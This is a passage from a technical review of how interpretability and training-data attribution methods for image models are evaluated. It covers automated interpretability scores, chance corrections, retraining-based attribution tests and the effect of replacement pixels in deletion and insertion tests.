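| DreamSim | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| DISTS | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.95 | about 0.50 |

The choice of metric made no practical difference when comparing models, where LPIPS did slightly better than DreamSim, but it made a large difference for single units. LPIPS would produce a much worse list of a network's least understandable units than DreamSim would. Model comparisons are less affected partly because a model's score is an average over many units, so overestimates for some units and underestimates for others cancel out.

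The correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 are probably also due in part to the difference between easy and hard questions. The comparison over models has 14 points for nine models because two of them appear in several settings. These seem to be the harder versions of the task from 2023, in which people did much worse. Any metric that has more trouble matching moderately activating photographs than extreme ones will correctly give those points lower scores. The correlations would then be weaker evidence that the metrics can distinguish between models on the same questions.

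Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried to automate the task with LPIPS in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. Their program picked the query photograph that LPIPS rated closest to any one of the nine strongly activating images. Its choices matched people's reasonably well only in the first two of the four ResNet-50 layers tested, where the area under the ROC curve reached 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One likely explanation is that units in later layers respond to objects and parts of objects, and two photographs of the same kind of object can differ in most of the visual details that LPIPS compares.

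Klindt and colleagues therefore kept their later analyses of artificial networks to the first layer. These analyses used a copy of the network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, whereas the human answers concerned a network trained on ordinary photographs. Their main finding was that directions combining several neurons are easier to understand than single neurons. It held when they replaced LPIPS with a comparison of average colour, and when they counted two images as similar only if they belonged to the same category. The advantage was largest for colour and smaller for category, but the combined directions came out ahead under every reference, which makes the finding more credible than a result from LPIPS alone.

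### From nine models to 835

Zimmermann and colleagues did not have to pay participants, so they could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The 2023 human experiment had found no such relationship for photographs, but it covered only nine models, too few to detect any but a very strong relationship.

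They found a similar pattern when they scored a ResNet-50 as they trained it. The score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined while accuracy kept rising. They suggest that a network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

DreamSim may also handle complex features less well than people do. LPIPS failed in this way on the later layers of ResNet-50. However, DreamSim came close to the noise ceiling on units drawn from many layers, and deeper layers generally scored higher than early ones, even though their units tend to respond to more complex things. Zimmermann and colleagues tried LPIPS and DISTS only on the units that people had judged, but scoring a whole model takes less than an hour on one graphics card. Running DISTS on a hundred of the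 835 models would show whether the link with accuracy depends on DreamSim.

### Getting the answer by elimination

A participant can sometimes solve the forced-choice task without knowing what the unit responds to. If several of the weakly activating references show corn, and so does one of the two query photographs, the other photograph must be the right answer, whatever it shows. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by repeating the task for two of the nine models, with the strongly activating references replaced by images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images carry little or no information about what strongly activates the unit, so people who relied on them should have been right half the time.

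They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, over 1,840 trials. Both figures are significantly above 50%. When Borowski and colleagues tested participants without any references, accuracy was close to chance, so the extra accuracy probably comes from the weakly activating references and not from the query photographs.

This advantage differs enough between the models to reverse their ranking. In 2023, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the control experiment's accuracy for each model from these scores. This puts ResNet-50 23.0 points above its chance level (83 − 60.0) and ViT-B/32 26.4 points above its own (80 − 53.6).

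Subtraction is only one way to correct for chance. Another is to divide each model's gain over chance by its largest possible gain, which is 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32. This gives 23.0/40 = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 0.569 for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 is narrowly ahead again.

The two corrections make different assumptions about how people solve the task. Suppose people recognise what the unit responds to on a share k of the trials, and on the rest use elimination, which succeeds with probability c. Their accuracy is then k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the correction with division. Subtraction is correct if elimination adds the same number of right answers however well people understand the unit. That seems less plausible, because someone who already knows the answer gains nothing from elimination. Division therefore looks like the better correction, though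 no direct evidence supports either assumption.

Sampling error is another reason for doubt. After subtraction, ViT-B/32 leads by 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points based only on the number of answers behind the four percentages. The control experiment shows that the original order of the two models is unreliable, but it doesn't establish the opposite order.

Whether elimination should count as cheating depends on what the score is for. The task measures how well people predict a unit's behaviour, and someone who knows that corn leaves the unit inactive can predict part of that behaviour. But success by elimination is misleading if the score is meant to show whether people can recognise what the unit detects.

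The Machine Interpretability Score has the same weakness, because its formula also gives credit for matching the weakly activating photograph to the weakly activating references. In the worked example above, if the strongly activating references were equally similar to both query photographs, the weakly activating references would still contribute a difference of 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, and the predicted probability of a correct choice would be 0.68. Some of the differences among the 835 models may therefore come from how well elimination works. Researchers could measure this by running the same control on the automated score, which requires no participants.

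### Pointing and describing instead of choosing

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that participants cannot answer by eliminating a wrong option. In both, participants see a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where the feature appears in those photographs. In one task they then click where they expect the feature in a new photograph, and in the other they describe the feature in a few words. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people, on six vision transformers. Two of these, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, which are trained on large general collections for use in many tasks.

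Colin and colleagues took the features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activations as a few active features from a large set, because they think single neurons are too likely to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata disputed this view, as a working hypothesis, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), and reported that nearly all last-layer neurons in an improved version of GoogLeNet are easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons in language models contribute two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

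Scoring a click requires knowing where the feature really is in the new photograph. Colin and colleagues take this location from RISE, an attribution method that hides random parts of an image and records the effect. Because this checks one explanation against another that could itself be wrong, they also scored the same clicks with heatmaps from HSIC, a different attribution method. The numbers below are each model's median score.

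| Model | Clicks scored with RISE | Clicks scored with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.738 |
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.692 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that the broad order of the models is similar under RISE and HSIC (rank correlation 0.71). Their main claim holds, since ViT-B beats the four foundation models of similar size with both methods. But its lead over the best of them shrinks from 0.063 with RISE to 0.014 with HSIC, and ViT-S drops from second place to fourth, behind CLIP and DINOv3. The two models trained on labels therefore both beat all the foundation models with RISE, but not with HSIC. RISE and HSIC both work by altering the image, so a different kind of reference might change the results more.

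The click score also has a chance-level problem. It depends on how many of the heatmap's pixels are darker than the one clicked, on a scale adjusted so that a spot of average brightness scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 chance, but the average score of a random click varies with the heatmap. If a share m of the pixels is darker than average, a random click scores 0.75 − 0.5m on average. That is 0.5 when half the pixels are darker than average and 0.35 when 80% are, as in a heatmap with one small bright spot. The scale therefore puts models with compact features at a disadvantage. Those models scored highest anyway, so a better correction would probably strengthen the finding that compact features are easier to locate.

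Scoring the written descriptions also requires a reference. Colin and colleagues used CLIP, which compares text with images, to measure how well each description matched the strongly activating photographs, then repeated the scoring with six other models of this type. Description by description, the new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.94 according to the paper's text, but at 0.70 to 0.91 according to its detailed results. Under all seven scorers, ViT-B ranked ahead of the four foundation models and SigLIP ranked last. The middle of the ranking was less stable. CLIP was the best foundation model under the original scorer but ranked behind both DINO models under BLIP, one of the other six.

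The models would have ranked quite differently if people had been asked how well they understood the features. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last both on the clicking task and on how well different people's descriptions agreed.

### Which model properties go with understandable features

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties of a model that predict how understandable its features are. They report no correlation with performance on standard tasks. For classification accuracy, however, the rank correlations were −0.48 for clicks and −0.60 for the match between descriptions and photographs, about as strong as the correlation that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models. The two studies do not conflict, because with only six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in size to be statistically significant, while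 a sample of 835 is large enough to detect a moderate relationship.

The same limit applies to their result on human similarity judgments. They tested whether models whose internal representations match these judgments more closely also have more understandable features. For fine-grained judgments, such as which of two variants of a picture is closer to an original, such models did not. The correlation between this match and click scores was −0.41 on the triplets that Fu and colleagues had collected for DreamSim. For coarse judgments about what kind of thing an object is, taken from the THINGS dataset, the correlation was 0.84. A model may thus have features that people can recognise because it groups objects into categories similar to theirs, even if it is no better than other models at matching their judgments of visual detail.

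This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. A second dataset of coarse judgments gave a correlation of 0.71, which is not significant, and Colin and colleagues computed more than two dozen such correlations on the same six models. The result also concerns similarity inside the models under study, so it does not count against using DreamSim as a stand-in for the participants. A metric in that role has to predict people's choices between photographs, and DreamSim did so almost as well as the human data allowed.

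## Tracing a generated image to its training data

Training-data attribution explains a model's output by identifying the training examples that most influenced it. For an image generator, those examples are images from a training set of thousands or billions. The attribution could affect who gets paid for a generated picture. The most direct way to test it requires measuring how much a picture has changed, usually with an image similarity metric.

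Most of the generators in this research are diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model receives images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. Its loss is the average error of these predictions. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often guided by a text prompt.

Attribution methods fall into a few families. Feature matching ignores the generator and runs the generated image and the training images through a vision model, such as CLIP or DINO, then picks the training images with the most similar features. Gradient methods calculate how training on each image would change the generator's weights, and pick the training images whose changes are most similar to those from the generated image. Unlearning methods alter the generator to raise its loss on the generated image, then look for training images on which its loss has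 also risen.

### Planting an influential image

In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) used fine-tuning to create pictures with a known training influence. They trained Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, a little further on an exemplar, either one photograph of an object or a few artworks in one style. This tied the exemplar to a new word, so the exemplar must have influenced pictures generated with that word in the prompt. An attribution method then had to find the exemplar among a million other images. The benchmark covers more than 18,000 fine-tuned models and 4 million pictures.

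The main score is the share of exemplar images that a method places in its top ten. Feature matching with standard vision models scored 19% to 55% for objects and 17% to 23% for styles, while random guessing would score about 0.001%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the planted answer is incomplete, because the original training images also influence every generated image. Suppose the exemplar is a photograph of a bird and the prompt asks for a charcoal drawing of it. Charcoal drawings in the original training data may influence the result as much as the photograph does, but a method that ranks them first scores lower.

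The benchmark also seems to favour feature matching. Its designers removed by hand the object categories in which the generated pictures did not resemble the exemplar, so it contains few cases where an exemplar influenced a picture without resembling it. The object photographs also come from ImageNet, which DINO and the other strongest vision models for objects were trained on. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute these models' advantage to that overlap.

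To see whether the results extend to ordinary training, they fine-tuned models on larger sets of unrelated photographs. Scores on the benchmark correlated well with scores for finding 10 or 100 such photographs, but less well for 1,000. The weaker correlation is worrying because an ordinary generator learns from far more than 1,000 images.

### Removing images and retraining

A more direct test is to remove the images that a method ranks highest, train a new generator from scratch on the rest, and generate a picture from the same starting noise. If the removed images were influential, the new picture should differ from the original. The test relies on seed consistency, the tendency of diffusion models trained separately on the same data to turn the same noise into similar pictures.

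Much the same team ran this test in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024), using a generator trained on COCO, a collection of 118,287 captioned photographs. For each of 110 pictures, they trained a separate model for each attribution method, and the COCO experiments took about 77,000 GPU hours. They measured the change by the rise in the model's loss on the original picture, the pixel error between the old and new pictures, and the CLIP similarity between them.

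The methods included the paper's own unlearning method, which later work calls AbU, and several gradient methods. *TRAK* (2023) introduced the first of the gradient methods. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) and *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) adapted it to diffusion models as JourneyTRAK and D-TRAK, respectively. These are the results after removing 4,000 images, or 3.4% of the collection.

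| Method | Rise in loss (×10⁻³) | Pixel error (×10⁻²) | CLIP similarity (lower means more change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.79 |
| CLIP features | 6.4 | 5.2 | 0.68 |
| DINO features | 8.1 | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| TRAK | 7.1 | 4.7 | 0.75 |
| JourneyTRAK | 5.7 | 5.4 | 0.75 |
| D-TRAK | 9.6 | 7.8 | 0.64 |
| AbU | 9.8 | 6.1 | 0.64 |

A different method leads each column, although only D-TRAK's lead in pixel error is clearly larger than the sampling error. Further down the rankings, TRAK does better than CLIP features on loss but worse on both image measures. The gap is about two standard errors for loss and six for CLIP similarity, so the reversal is probably real. TRAK also does better than JourneyTRAK on loss but worse on pixel error. Wang and colleagues suggest that JourneyTRAK does poorly on loss because it uses gradients from a single noise level, whereas the evaluation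 averages the loss over many. If so, a method's score on loss depends partly on how closely its calculation resembles the evaluation's.

Removing random images produces a pixel error of 4.0, about two-thirds of AbU's 6.1, which suggests that much of the change has nothing to do with attribution. Still, the better methods find influential images. Removing AbU's top 500 images raised the loss as much as removing about 57,500 random ones, compared with 55,800 for D-TRAK and 44,300 for DINO.

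Wang and colleagues also ran some of the methods on part of the exemplar benchmark. For objects, D-TRAK did worse there than DINO features fine-tuned on that benchmark, though it had beaten the same features on loss and pixel error after retraining. This reversal is harder to interpret because the benchmark uses a much larger generator, on which gradient approximations may be less accurate, and because the features had the advantage of training on the same kind of test.

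### Four measures of the same change

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, reduced the amount of retraining by testing 20 pictures at once. They removed the top-ranked 2% of training images for each picture, up to 40% of the data in total, and retrained once. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a picture changes more after this removal than after a random removal of the same size.

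*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with newer methods. Both studies measured change with SSIM, LPIPS, CLIP and SSCD (a model trained to detect copied images). In the table of the 2026 COCO results, MUCS is the unlearning method from the earlier study, DAS and TID are gradient methods, and TIDE is a faster approximation of TID.

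| Method | SSIM | SSCD | LPIPS | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP features | 0.648 | 0.678 | 0.691 | 0.799 |
| DINO features | 0.683 | 0.712 | 0.718 | 0.811 |
| D-TRAK | 0.696 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.698 |
| DAS | 0.718 | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.739 |
| MUCS | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.757 | 0.755 |
| TIDE | 0.738 | 0.727 | 0.781 | 0.748 |
| TID | 0.773 | 0.757 | 0.813 | 0.788 |

CLIP features rank last under SSIM, SSCD and LPIPS, but second under CLIP similarity. DINO features rank sixth under SSIM and first under CLIP similarity. The retrained models and the pictures are the same in every column, so these differences must come from the measure of change. DINO's lead over TID is smaller than the standard errors, but the earlier study found the same pattern on COCO, where both kinds of features beat MUCS only under CLIP similarity. The two studies share authors and a procedure, so their agreement is not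 fully independent confirmation.

The shared feature space can't fully explain why CLIP features do well under CLIP similarity, because DINO features do slightly better and also beat CLIP features on that measure in the 2024 experiment. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports a CLIP similarity of 0.63 both for DINO features alone and for DINO features combined with CLIP's text features. CLIP similarity seems to favour feature matching in general, probably because feature matching finds images with the same subject. Removing those images from the training data makes the generator draw a different subject, which strongly affects CLIP similarity.

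On this account, the measures partly assess different things. SSIM mainly measures whether the picture kept its arrangement of light and dark, and CLIP similarity whether it kept its subject, so they could disagree even if both worked perfectly. But both studies also average the four scores, which makes sense only if the scores measure the same thing. In the earlier study, CLIP and DINO features average 0.716 and 0.720 on COCO, narrowly ahead of the gradient methods D-TRAK and DAS at 0.713 and 0.715. Without CLIP similarity, the gradient methods lead, averaging 0.723 and 0.727 against 0.701 and 0.704 for the features.

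The choice of measure matters less where the methods differ more in performance. MUCS came first under all four measures on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs in both studies, and TID did the same on ArtBench-10's paintings in the later study. The COCO generator was also the only one prompted with CLIP's text embeddings, which may have tied its pictures more closely to what CLIP measures.

Reimplementing a method can apparently change its rank more than changing the reference metric does. Wang and colleagues found AbU among the best methods on COCO photographs. Serrà and colleagues also tested it on those photographs, and it scored between 0.52 and 0.54 under all four similarity measures, barely better than random removal. They used a different generator and tuned AbU's settings on CIFAR-10, and they suggest that those settings are hard to get right.

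### Predicting models trained on random subsets

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), introduced in *TRAK*, tests all the attributions together instead of only the highest. The evaluator trains models on many random subsets S₁, …, S_m of the training data and records some output f of each model for the picture x. The attribution method predicts each output by adding up its scores τ for the images in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation ρ between the actual and predicted outputs, as *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, defines it:

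$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,x)=\rho\left(\{f(x;\theta_{S_j})\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(x)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\right)$$

Here θ_{S_j} denotes the weights of the model trained on subset S_j. Suppose a method gives images A, B, C and D the scores 5, 3, 1 and 0. It predicts 8 for a model trained on A and B, 6 for A and C, and 3 for B and D. If the actual outputs are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, they are in the same order as the predictions, so the LDS is 1. Swapping the first two outputs lowers the LDS to 0.5.

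For diffusion models, the output f is usually the training loss, as in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), though it could be a similarity between pictures. Using the loss avoids choosing a similarity metric, but the loss can change without a visible change in the picture. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) introduced DAS, which uses a different output function, but even that paper evaluates the method by how well it predicts the loss.

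Wang and colleagues chose not to use the LDS because it assumes that influence adds up, which does not hold for feature matching or for their own method. For example, if a collection holds ten near-identical copies of a painting, a random half of the collection contains at least one copy about 99.9% of the time. The LDS would therefore measure almost nothing about the effect of removing all ten, whereas removing the top-ranked images tests that effect directly.

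*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) applies the LDS to whole contributors, such as all the works of one artist, and to properties of a generator's output as a whole. One test used a generator trained on 20 classes of small photographs and two measures of image quality. The Inception score is higher when a classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover many classes, while FID compares the statistics of generated and real images. The paper's own method had the highest LDS on both measures, 0.80 for the Inception score and 0.51 for FID. An earlier method based on partial fine-tuning came third for the Inception score, at 0.40, but ranked behind most of the others for FID, at −0.14.

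Some of the sign changes in these results may occur only because better images have a higher Inception score but a lower FID. Average CLIP similarity, for example, scored −0.21 for the Inception score and 0.20 for FID. If FID's sign was not reversed before the correlation was computed, the two measures agree.

### Whether influential images look similar

People often check an attribution by looking for a resemblance between the generated image and the training image. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) tested whether the training images that influence a generated image are the ones that look similar to it. To remove an image's influence without retraining, they built each generator as an ensemble of small diffusion models whose predictions are averaged. Each model trains on about half the data, and each training image is assigned to a unique combination of models.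 Dropping every model trained on a given image removes that image's influence completely and leaves at least one model trained on each of the other images.

To compare this ablation with retraining, they used 384 small images of digits or clothing. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they listed the eight training images whose removal changed the picture most, measured by the Euclidean distance between pixels. They also listed the eight training images most similar to the picture under each of five distances. For one of the two image sets, the table counts the generated pictures whose two lists shared at least one image. Chance alone would produce about 159.

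| How removal was carried out | Euclidean | LPIPS | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 | DINO patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 272 | 262 | 236 | 225 | 267 |
| Retraining | 283 | 279 | 273 | 261 | 251 |
| Approximate ablation | 838 | 822 | 715 | 667 | 747 |

OpenCLIP is a version of CLIP, and DINO patch compares the two images region by region. Under every distance, influential images look similar more often than chance predicts, but the lists usually have no images in common. Changing the distance affects the overlap much less than using the approximation in the last row, which estimates the effect of ablation from derivatives. The approximation roughly triples the overlap, so someone who judged methods by resemblance would prefer it to the exact calculation.

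Euclidean distance gives the most overlap in every row and in the corresponding results for the other image set. This may reflect a small advantage from using the same metric as the influence ranking, though many of the differences are within sampling error.

As training sets grew, resemblance to a training image became a poorer guide to that image's influence. Dai and Gifford found generated digits that had a near-copy among 8,192 training images but did not visibly change when it was removed. Across 23 generators, they also measured how much a generated image could change when any single source was removed. This distance shrank as the training set grew, and they conclude that images become harder to attribute to one source. The trend was statistically significant under Euclidean distance, LPIPS and OpenCLIP, but not under the two DINO distances (p = 0.06 and 0.14). With 23 generators trained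 on several kinds of image, the DINO results are weak evidence against the trend, but they make the conclusion less secure than the Euclidean result alone suggests.

### When the retrained models disagree

Retraining also involves chance, because each run uses different random starting weights and a different data order. In *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (August 2026), Briq, Fried and colleagues measured how much this matters. Flow-matching models resemble diffusion models, but learn a velocity that carries noise to an image along a path. They trained on 28,000 celebrity photographs, divided into 12 clusters by DINOv2 features, and retrained without each cluster in turn. They counted a cluster as the most influential for a picture if removing it changed the picture most, measured in the compressed representation in which the generator works.

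When Briq and colleagues repeated the retraining with different random seeds, the most influential cluster was the same in two runs only 25% of the time, compared with 8.33% by chance. The rank correlation between two runs across all 12 clusters was about 0.15. For each cluster, the researchers therefore trained five models without it and used the average change as the reference.

| Method | Top cluster correct, one seed | Five seeds | Rank correlation, one seed | Five seeds |
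|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 25.0% | 33.3% | 0.132 | 0.286 |
| CLIP features | 27.9% | 42.9% | 0.183 | 0.321 |
| Closed-form method | 29.5% | 48.4% | 0.232 | 0.373 |
| DINOv2 features | 32.2% | 51.6% | 0.220 | 0.369 |

The ideal velocity has an exact formula, a weighted sum over the training images, and the closed-form method adds up each cluster's weight along the path. It is slightly worse than DINOv2 features at identifying the top cluster but slightly better at ordering all 12. *GUDA* (2026), which attributes images to groups of training images, also finds that results depend on the summary score used. CLIP similarity is competitive on a ranking score but usually weaker at identifying the top group.

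Every method scored higher against the five-seed reference, although the methods had not changed. By a standard formula, if single runs correlate at r, the average of n runs has reliability nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is 0.47 for r = 0.15 and n = 5. A method that predicted the true average effects exactly would correlate with the reference at about the square root of the reference's reliability, or 0.68 with five seeds and 0.39 with one. These noise ceilings are rough because the formula assumes ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations. The closed-form method reaches about 60% of the ceiling with one seed and 55% with five, so the reduction in noise is enough to explain its higher score.

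A noisy reference also exaggerates influence, because the largest of 12 noisy numbers tends to be too large by luck. With one seed, removing the top cluster moved pictures by 0.80 on average, compared with 0.59 for a random cluster. With five seeds the figures were 0.72 and 0.58, so about a third of the apparent difference had been noise.

Even with the five-seed reference, the two leading methods are too close to separate. DINOv2 leads in identifying the top cluster by 3.2 percentage points, or about 16 of the stated 512 pictures. The actual number of pictures may be smaller, since the reported 33.3% and 42.9% are impossible with 512 pictures but possible with 63.

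DINOv2 might have led because its features also defined the clusters and supplied the generator's representation. Briq and colleagues changed these one at a time, so neither experiment removed both possible advantages. With a generator that used a different representation, DINOv2 features still led, at 34.4% against 28.1% for CLIP features and the closed-form method. With clusters based on CLIP features, the best DINOv2 score fell to 18.9%, only about a percentage point ahead of the best CLIP score.

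A reference this noisy can still show that a method beats chance and, with enough pictures, can rank methods that perform very differently. Random noise lowers every method's score without favouring any, so more seeds and pictures help, but they don't correct a measure that systematically favours one kind of method, as CLIP similarity did on COCO.

Claims about a single generated image are much less reliable. If the owner of the most influential cluster were paid based on one retraining, a second retraining would identify a different cluster three times out of four. Averaging over seeds gives a more stable result, but it estimates what the training procedure would typically produce without those images. In their retraining comparison, Dai and Gifford instead fixed the initial weights and the order of the data, and replaced the removed training image with a black one. This isolates the training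 image's effect in one particular run, though another run might give a different answer.

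## Deletion and insertion tests and the choice of replacement pixels

Removing part of the input takes much less compute than removing training images, because it doesn't require retraining the model. But an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the evaluator has to choose a replacement for each deleted one, such as black, the average colour of the dataset, the matching pixel from a blurred copy of the photograph, or random noise.

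### The two tests

In the deletion test, the evaluator ranks the pixels by a heatmap and replaces them a few at a time, most important first. After each step, the evaluator runs the classifier on the altered image and records its output for the class it originally predicted. These outputs form a curve. If the heatmap is faithful, the curve should fall early, so a smaller area under it is better. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) calls the same procedure pixel flipping.

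The insertion test starts with an image that contains only replacement pixels and restores the original ones, again with the most important first. Here the output should rise early, so a larger area is better. With N steps and an output of y_k after step k, the area in either test is

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{y_{k-1}+y_k}{2}$$

Only the order of the pixels matters, so two heatmaps that look quite different get the same score if they rank the pixels alike.

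If both tests use the same replacement, inserting the most important pixels first produces the same images as deleting the least important first, in the opposite order. The insertion test therefore checks whether the model can do without the lowest-ranked pixels, while the deletion test checks whether it depends on the highest-ranked ones. In practice, the two tests often use different replacements. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) use zeros for deletion and blur for insertion, which they call the standard.

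### Five attribution methods

The gradient, also called saliency, is the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients uses a starting image x⁰, often black, and averages the gradient along a straight path from there to the actual image x. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's two values:

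$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x^0_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Occlusion replaces one pixel or patch and records how far the output falls. RISE hides random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the average output over the altered images where that pixel is visible.

Suppose a model computes f = x₁ + 2x₂. At x = (3, 1) the output is 5, and the methods give these scores.

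| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from (2.5, 0) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Occlusion with zeros | 3 | 2 |
| RISE with zeros, hiding each input half the time | 4 | 3.5 |

### Opposite orders for the same model and input

The deletion test can settle which input should come first, but its answer depends on the replacement.

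| Replacement | Deleted first | Outputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x₁ | 5, 2, 0 | 2.25 |
| (0, 0) | x₂ | 5, 3, 0 | 2.75 |
| (2.5, 0) | x₁ | 5, 4.5, 2.5 | 4.125 |
| (2.5, 0) | x₂ | 5, 3, 2.5 | 3.375 |

Deleting x₁ first gives the smaller area when the replacement values are zeros, but deleting x₂ first does when they are (2.5, 0). Replacing x₁ with 2.5 has little effect because its actual value is 3. Similarly, grey filling hardly changes a pixel that was already nearly grey.

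In a linear model, replacing input i with r_i lowers the output by w_i(x_i − r_i), where w_i is the input's weight. Earlier drops affect more of the deletion curve, so deleting inputs in order from the largest drop to the smallest gives the best score. Integrated gradients computes exactly these drops when its baseline is the replacement image. If an evaluator fills deleted pixels with black, integrated gradients with a black baseline therefore gets the best possible score on a linear model.

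In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove two propositions about the choice of replacement. The first is that for a linear model with zeros as the replacement, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best order. The second is that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, are best when the evaluator instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel's value.

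The second proposition has the wrong sign. Noise between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so adding it to an input with a positive weight raises the average output. In the example, following the gradient's order and altering x₂ first gives average outputs of 5, 6 and 6.5 and an area of 5.875. Altering x₁ first gives 5, 5.5 and 6.5 and a smaller area of 5.625. The gradient's order would be best if the noise lowered the inputs on average. The experiments in the same paper also replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them, which for a linear model has the same average effect as replacing them with a constant. The broader claim that the best method depends on the replacement is still correct, as the (0, 0) and (2.5, 0) cases show.

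Whether a reversal between black and blur is a defect depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who wants to explain why an image scores higher than a black one should use black, and someone interested in the difference from a blurred copy should use blur. But most evaluators use black only to represent a pixel's absence. For them, both replacements are meant to answer the same question, so a reversal is an error.

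### Eleven replacements on a real classifier

Picard and colleagues used the deletion test to evaluate more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, with over 2,000 photographs. They replaced the deleted pixels in eleven ways, including with constant colours, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled image frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much depending on the replacement that a researcher could choose one that made a favoured method look good.

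In a comparison of 14,000 explanations, insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings across the eleven replacements. This is surprising, because for a linear model the best order is the same in both tests, so insertion should be just as sensitive to the replacement. Picard and colleagues suggest that the stability is misleading. The insertion test begins with an image unlike anything in the training data, and the methods that do best are those that most quickly make the image resemble that data, whatever the replacement was.

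They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the classifier's feature space. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. This difference is partly built into the tests, because a good heatmap makes the insertion curve rise when few original pixels have been restored, so a high insertion score has to come mostly from heavily altered images. The concern is still fair, since rankings can be stable because every replacement produces the same kind of error. Insertion rankings were also less stable across replacements when Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison on a vision transformer.

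Odd-looking images can also distort the deletion test. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, compared deleting random pixels with deleting those chosen by Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions using a network's last convolutional layer. Deleting random pixels lowered the output of VGG-16 faster. This is probably because scattered replacements spoil the texture of the whole image, which confuses the classifier regardless of where the important pixels are. The test would still score a heatmap of pure noise as a better explanation than Grad-CAM's.

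Curves with different shapes can also have the same area under them. In a deletion experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), integrated gradients made the output fall fastest at first, but its curve then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network. A steep early fall may therefore mean that a method has found pixels the classifier is oddly sensitive to, rather than pixels that show the object.

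### Choosing a better replacement

A good replacement would remove the information in a pixel without making the image unlike the model's training data. Picard and colleagues found a trade-off between these aims. The standard replacements that removed more information, judged by how far they reduced the classifier's outputs, also pushed images further from the training data. Even when an image consisted entirely of replacement pixels, ResNet-50 still confidently assigned it to a class in most cases.

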